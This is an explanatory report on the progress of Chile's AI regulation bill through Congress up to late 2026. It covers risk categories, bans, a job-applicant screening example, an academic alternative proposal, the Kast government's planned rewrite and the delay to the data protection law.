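The Chamber kept the four risk levels but applied them to uses of AI rather than to the technology itself. This change partly addresses Rodrigo Durán's objection about models with many uses, but it does not address faults introduced during training.

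Digital Policy Alert describes a high-risk use under the Chamber's text as one that presents a significant risk of affecting fundamental rights. CADE Project also mentions health and safety. Neither mentions the environment or consumer protection, which were in the government's original definition, so the category may have narrowed.

The general principles still include human control, technical robustness, and results that affected people can understand. The government's June slides also list privacy and data governance, fairness and non-discrimination, and social well-being. The government bill had no fines for breaching the principles. Digital Policy Alert presents some of them as requirements, but that does not show that deputies added fines.

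The Chamber shortened the text but kept its central regulatory method. The duties for high-risk uses closely follow the government bill and require continuous risk management, data governance, security standards, technical documentation, and logs that an auditor can check.

The bans on subliminal manipulation and on real-time remote biometric identification in public places also survived. The manipulation ban covers techniques that induce harmful behaviour or undermine a person's ability to decide, except in therapy to which the person has explicitly consented. Neither Digital Policy Alert nor CADE Project describes what happened to the broad police exception to the biometric ban.

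The ban on emotion recognition at work and school is less certain to have survived. ECIJA listed it in September, but Amunátegui and colleagues note that Article 3 defines an "emotion recognition system" and no other article uses the term. The ban may have been deleted and the definition kept, or the ban may use a different term.

Regulatory sandboxes stayed in the bill. According to the June slides, a body with regulatory or supervisory powers would have to authorise each one. The slides also present sandboxes as a way for the state to prepare to enforce the law, which depends on the authority having staff who can understand the tests.

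The penalties are the least certain part. Amunátegui and colleagues confirm that the Chamber's text covers breaches and sanctions, but it is unclear from the descriptions of the October text whether deputies kept the government bill's maximum fines.

### An example: screening job applicants

Suppose a company in Santiago buys software that ranks CVs and rejects the lowest-scoring third before a recruiter sees them. The developer trained it on the company's past hiring decisions, which favoured men. The software may learn to score women lower even if its input doesn't include an applicant's sex, because other details in a CV can reveal it.

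Under the government bill, this software would probably have been high-risk because it could cause serious discrimination, but the employer could not have been sure until the science ministry issued its list. If the software also analysed video interviews to infer applicants' emotions, it could have fallen under the ban on emotion recognition in workplaces, which carried a maximum fine of 20,000 UTM.

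For the ordinary CV-ranking version, the developer and the employer would have had to ensure that someone managed the risk of discrimination, examined the training data and kept technical records and logs. A trained person would have had to supervise the system and, in practice, would have needed the time and authority to overturn a rejection, because merely approving the software's list would have done little to protect applicants. The employer would also have had to monitor the results and, after a serious incident, notify the affected applicants within 72 hours.

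The company would have classified the software, and nobody would have inspected it before its launch. The Data Protection Agency could have investigated later, perhaps after a complaint. A breach of the high-risk duties could have led to a fine of up to 10,000 UTM, about 650 million pesos at the mid-2024 rate. A rejected applicant could have brought a separate civil claim.

Under the Chamber's text, the classification would depend on how the employer used the software. Automatically rejecting applicants would still probably be high-risk because it threatens equal treatment, but using the same program only to put CVs in a standard format might not be. The main duties would be much the same. The principles would also call for human control and an explanation that applicants could understand. A chatbot conducting the first interview would have to identify itself as artificial.

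If the employer ignored these duties, the consequences would depend on whether the Data Protection Agency kept its powers. If it did, it could investigate and impose a fine, of up to 10,000 UTM if the government's scale also survived. If deputies removed those powers, the text would contain penalties without a clear authority to impose them on a private employer. The Council for Transparency might be able to act if the employer were a ministry, but its role under the public-information law would do little for someone rejected by a supermarket.

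## The bill in the Senate (October 2025 to December 2026)

The Chamber's text reached the Senate in October 2025 and spent about a year in the Senate committee. The change of government probably explains much of the wait. José Antonio Kast, a right-wing critic of Boric, won the presidency in December 2025 and took office in March 2026. His ministers inherited the bill and later decided to replace it. Meanwhile, the Chamber approved in general a separate AI bill on deepfakes in July 2026, with 128 votes, according to Cooperativa's *Diputados aprobaron en general proyecto que regula la IA* (2026).

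### The Catholic University study

In December 2025, Amunátegui and colleagues published a critique of the bill and an alternative to it. They object to having one framework law for all AI and to fixing risk categories in advance.

They argue that AI is a general-purpose technology whose dangers depend on where people use it, and they compare a framework law for AI to a "framework law on electricity". A customer-service chatbot raises questions of consumer law, while one that assists surgeons raises questions of medical liability. They also share the witnesses' worry about overlap with existing law, especially in heavily regulated sectors such as banking, health and transport.

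The study instead proposes that Congress amend existing laws wherever AI exposes a gap, starting with those on consumer relations, motor vehicles and medical devices. Specialised regulators would then supervise AI as part of their normal work.

The study proposes stricter rules for the state than for companies, on the grounds that the state is harder to hold responsible. Before a public body used AI to allocate benefits, it would have to register the system and obtain an audit report showing that it had been tested. Anyone with an interest could request the report, and people would have a right to understandable reasons for decisions about them. These rules would help with the opaque public systems that María Paz Hermosilla had described to deputies, but they are also a form of prior control, which the study rejects for private companies.

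Amunátegui and colleagues propose replacing the risk categories with minimum legal standards for building any AI system. Developers would have to provide information, keep their work reasonably traceable and test it in proportion to the harm they could foresee. The level of care required would depend on whether someone developed, supplied, integrated or used the system. The proposal would also remove the bill's fines, and civil courts would decide who pays for harm.

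Victims would normally have to prove fault. Courts could reverse the burden of proof only if the operator had broken its duty of traceability or destroyed technical evidence. Companies with certified compliance with an international standard would get a "safe harbour", meaning the law would presume they had taken due care. The study suggests ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, or the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards institute.

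### How well the alternative holds up

The electricity comparison is a stronger objection to the original government bill than to the Chamber's text, which classifies uses of AI. But it still partly applies to the Chamber's text, because that text defines "use" to include developing, testing and validating a system. The developer of a general-purpose model might therefore have to classify it before knowing what customers would do with it.

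The proposal's weakest part is its reliance on courts. Amunátegui and colleagues themselves observe that digital technology can cause small harms to many people, who often have no standing to sue and too little at stake individually to make suing worthwhile. A public authority can act in such cases without waiting for a lawsuit.

The safe harbour would make lawsuits harder still. A woman rejected by CV-ranking software, for example, would have to find out that the employer had used it, prove fault and overcome the presumption in favour of a certified company. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, so a company could meet the standard and still sell a biased product. NIST's framework is voluntary and has no official certification scheme.

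Sector-by-sector reform would also take a long time. Congress has already spent more than three years on one AI bill, and the study's approach could require a separate reform for each sector. Harms that no regulator clearly covers might get no attention. Since the study recommends the same minimum standards for every AI system, Congress would still need a general law to impose them.

Its foreign examples take different approaches. Singapore has no law that regulates AI directly and relies on sector rules, data protection law and voluntary guidance. China regulates particular applications and has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. Japan passed a general AI law in 2025, with basic principles and duties for companies but no risk categories. Japan's law supports dropping the categories but counts against the claim that a general law is a mistake in itself.

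Both sides can also cite the Senate. According to Amunátegui and colleagues, the Senate committee's work in 2023 led to the conclusion that Chile was not ready for a framework law. The science ministry's June 2025 slides, published by CCS, list the same committee's work among the bill's sources. The accounts are partly compatible, because the Senate's 2023 panel also agreed that Chile should regulate the basic principles of AI.

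The ministry under Boric defended a framework law, arguing that AI was spreading through key sectors, threatened fundamental rights and needed rules in line with those abroad. These are good reasons for common protections, but they don't show that four risk levels are the best way to provide them.

### The Kast government's plan

Kast's science minister, Ximena Lincolao, agreed with the study about the risk categories. T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026) reported on 30 August that she considered the bill "incongruent" and too close to European law, with its focus on preventing risks and banning uses. She preferred the approach of the United States and Singapore, which she thought encouraged investment and innovation. The government promised a substitute amendment within days.

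Lincolao explained her reasoning during a trip to the United States, in an interview with the newspaper El Mercurio that GDA republished as *Es importante que Chile cree tecnología* (2026). She said Chile and its neighbours were adopting AI but not creating it. She argued that the people who build a technology know its risks best and therefore know how to reduce them, so a country that creates nothing is left worrying about "risks created by others". She called the choice between safety and innovation a "false dilemma".

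She has a point about expertise, since a country with its own AI engineers is better able to judge foreign systems. But developers also have commercial reasons to play down risks, and they may have little reason to fix a biased program even when they know how, because the people it harms are often not their customers.

In October, Lincolao told Gómez (2026), in *Ximena Lincolao*, that fear "paralyses" and that the tone of the debate had to change. She acknowledged that AI would increase unemployment and proposed training in response. Cooperativa's *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA* (2026) adds that she emphasised teaching oneself and gave YouTube as one example.

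Her descriptions of the draft are short on detail, but some elements are clear:

- no risk categories
- sandboxes with different levels of oversight and regulation
- international standards, with certificates that match those of other countries
- evaluation of frontier models, meaning the most advanced AI models

The last item is surprising in a plan meant to loosen the rules. It could help with the gap Rodrigo Durán identified at the hearings, since evaluators might find faults in a general-purpose model that its users would miss. But Chile would need skilled evaluators and access to the models, and Lincolao did not explain who would evaluate them or what would happen if a model failed.

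La Tribuna's *Chile avanza hacia una ley* (2026) describes the government's approach as more flexible, with requirements that depend on where someone uses a system and what consequences it may have. The Chamber's risk levels also depend on use, so the two approaches differ less than the rhetoric suggests. Without risk categories, though, companies may find it harder to know beforehand which duties apply, and uncertainty was one of the main complaints about the original bill.

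The government still wants a framework law, so the study's objection to such laws also applies to its plan. The bill included support for innovation as well as prohibitions. Aisén Etcheverry, Boric's science minister when his government filed the bill, had promoted that support to business leaders, and Lincolao's draft keeps one of those measures, the sandboxes.

Other experts questioned the change of direction. They warned that the government would have to cut bureaucracy without leaving people's rights unprotected (Corvalán, 2026, *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno*). Álvarez and Mena (2024), cited in the Catholic University study, had identified a related danger, that a flexible framework of ethical principles may never lead to concrete practice.

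It also matters which countries Chile uses as models. Singapore's light approach to AI works alongside data protection rules already in force, while Chile's new rules have yet to take effect. The United States can influence many of the largest AI developers in ways Chile can't, because they are based there.

### Why the committee voted without the amendment

The government's amendment did not arrive within days. In late September, *Con visitas a la NASA y a la Casa Blanca* (Corvalán, 2026) reported that ministers were still preparing it while a Chilean delegation in Washington gathered ideas from other countries. By then the ministry had promised a text by the end of the month, but it missed that date too.

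The Senate committee then went ahead and approved the bill in general, unanimously according to CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley*. Gandolfi (2026), in *Ley de IA en Chile*, dates the approval to 26 October. News outlets reported it on 4 November, but Gandolfi's column appeared on 3 November, so the vote must have come before the news reports. Rojo Edwards chairs the committee, whose other members are Daniella Cicardini, Ricardo Celis, Luciano Cruz-Coke and Manuel José Ossandón.

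According to CNN Chile, the senators had waited for the substitute amendment and held the vote because the government had not filed it. They gave up little, since a senator could approve the bill in general and still support a complete rewrite. The vote also allowed the committee to propose a deadline of 4 December 2026 for amendments, and the ministry was expected to present its own text by then.

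Disagreement within the government probably contributed to the delay. Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026) reported on 4 November that the president's advisers, the Finance Ministry and the ministry that manages the government's bills in Congress had raised technical, legal and fiscal objections to Lincolao's draft. One dispute concerned 100% accelerated depreciation, which would let technology companies deduct the full cost of equipment from their taxable profits at once rather than over several years. A company building a data centre would pay much less tax early on, and the state would collect that money later.

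The tax break might also face objections in Congress. Chile's Constitution requires tax laws to begin in the Chamber, so opponents could argue that the government may not add a tax break in the Senate. Amendments must also relate directly to a bill's central ideas. Replacing the risk categories should meet that test, but a tax break for an industry is easier to challenge.

Press reports on the vote give some indication of what the Chamber had left in the bill. CNN Chile, relying on the Senate's explanation, mentions fines of up to 20,000 UTM, stricter duties in fields including employment, and a new institution to supervise compliance and audit high-risk systems. The amount suggests that the government's top fine survived. It is less clear whether its enforcement plan did, because the government bill relied on the planned Data Protection Agency rather than a new institution. La Tribuna calls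 the text a parliamentary motion from 2023, so the press may have mixed up different versions.

### The delay to the data protection law

If the Data Protection Agency keeps its role in enforcing the AI law, it will start later than planned. The 2024 data protection reform was due to take effect on 1 December 2026, but the government asked Congress for another year. According to Senado de Chile's *Protección de datos personales* (2026), the delay was meant to give companies and public bodies more time to adapt and the agency time to write its rules. Felipe Harboe, a former senator, suggested phasing in the reform instead while keeping its main provisions in force.

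Congress agreed to a slightly shorter delay. By the end of October, the version in the Senate had the new date of October 2027, CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto que posterga hasta octubre de 2027* reported. The Chamber approved the delay in November, leaving it ready to become law, according to El Mostrador's *Cámara aprueba postergar Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2026). 24 Horas' *La ley se posterga, pero los riesgos siguen* gives the exact date as 15 October 2027.

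An AI law that took effect before then could impose duties without a working regulator to enforce them. If both laws took effect around the same time, the agency would have to start enforcing them together. Congress could avoid both problems by setting a later start date for the AI law and giving the agency a separate budget for the extra work.

The new timetable also calls for the agency's governing council to be appointed early, so that it can prepare before October 2027. The government wanted to enlarge the council from three members to five. The President nominates its members, and two-thirds of serving senators must agree, so the government will probably need opposition votes. A column in El Mostrador's *Ley de Datos Personales* (2026) argued on 21 November that the extra ten and a half months would make sense only if the government used them to appoint the council, set up the agency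 and publish its guidance on time.

The delay also weakens an argument in the Catholic University study. Amunátegui and colleagues argue that Chile needs no special AI rules on bias because the data protection reform and an existing anti-discrimination law already cover it, but the reform will give a rejected job applicant no new protection until October 2027.

### What happens next

It is unconfirmed whether the full Senate has voted on the AI bill, which was ready for the floor but still awaiting a vote in early November 2026. It is also unconfirmed whether the government filed its substitute amendment by 4 December. That deadline was provisional because, according to Gandolfi, the full Senate still had to ratify it. If the government missed it, the Senate can still set a later date for filing.

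After general approval on the floor, the bill must still go through an article-by-article stage. If the Senate leaves the Chamber's text unchanged, Congress sends the bill to the President.

Any changes the Senate makes go back to the Chamber, where deputies can accept or reject them but can't add their own. If the Senate adopted Lincolao's model, deputies would be voting on a bill very different from the one the Chamber passed in October 2025. Many of them would also be new, since every seat in the Chamber was up for election in November 2025.

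If deputies reject the changes, a joint committee with equal numbers of deputies and senators negotiates a compromise, which both houses must approve. If that fails, the President can ask the Chamber to reconsider the Senate's version. Deputies can block the disputed parts with a two-thirds vote. If a smaller majority opposes them, the Senate can still pass them with the votes of two-thirds of the senators present.
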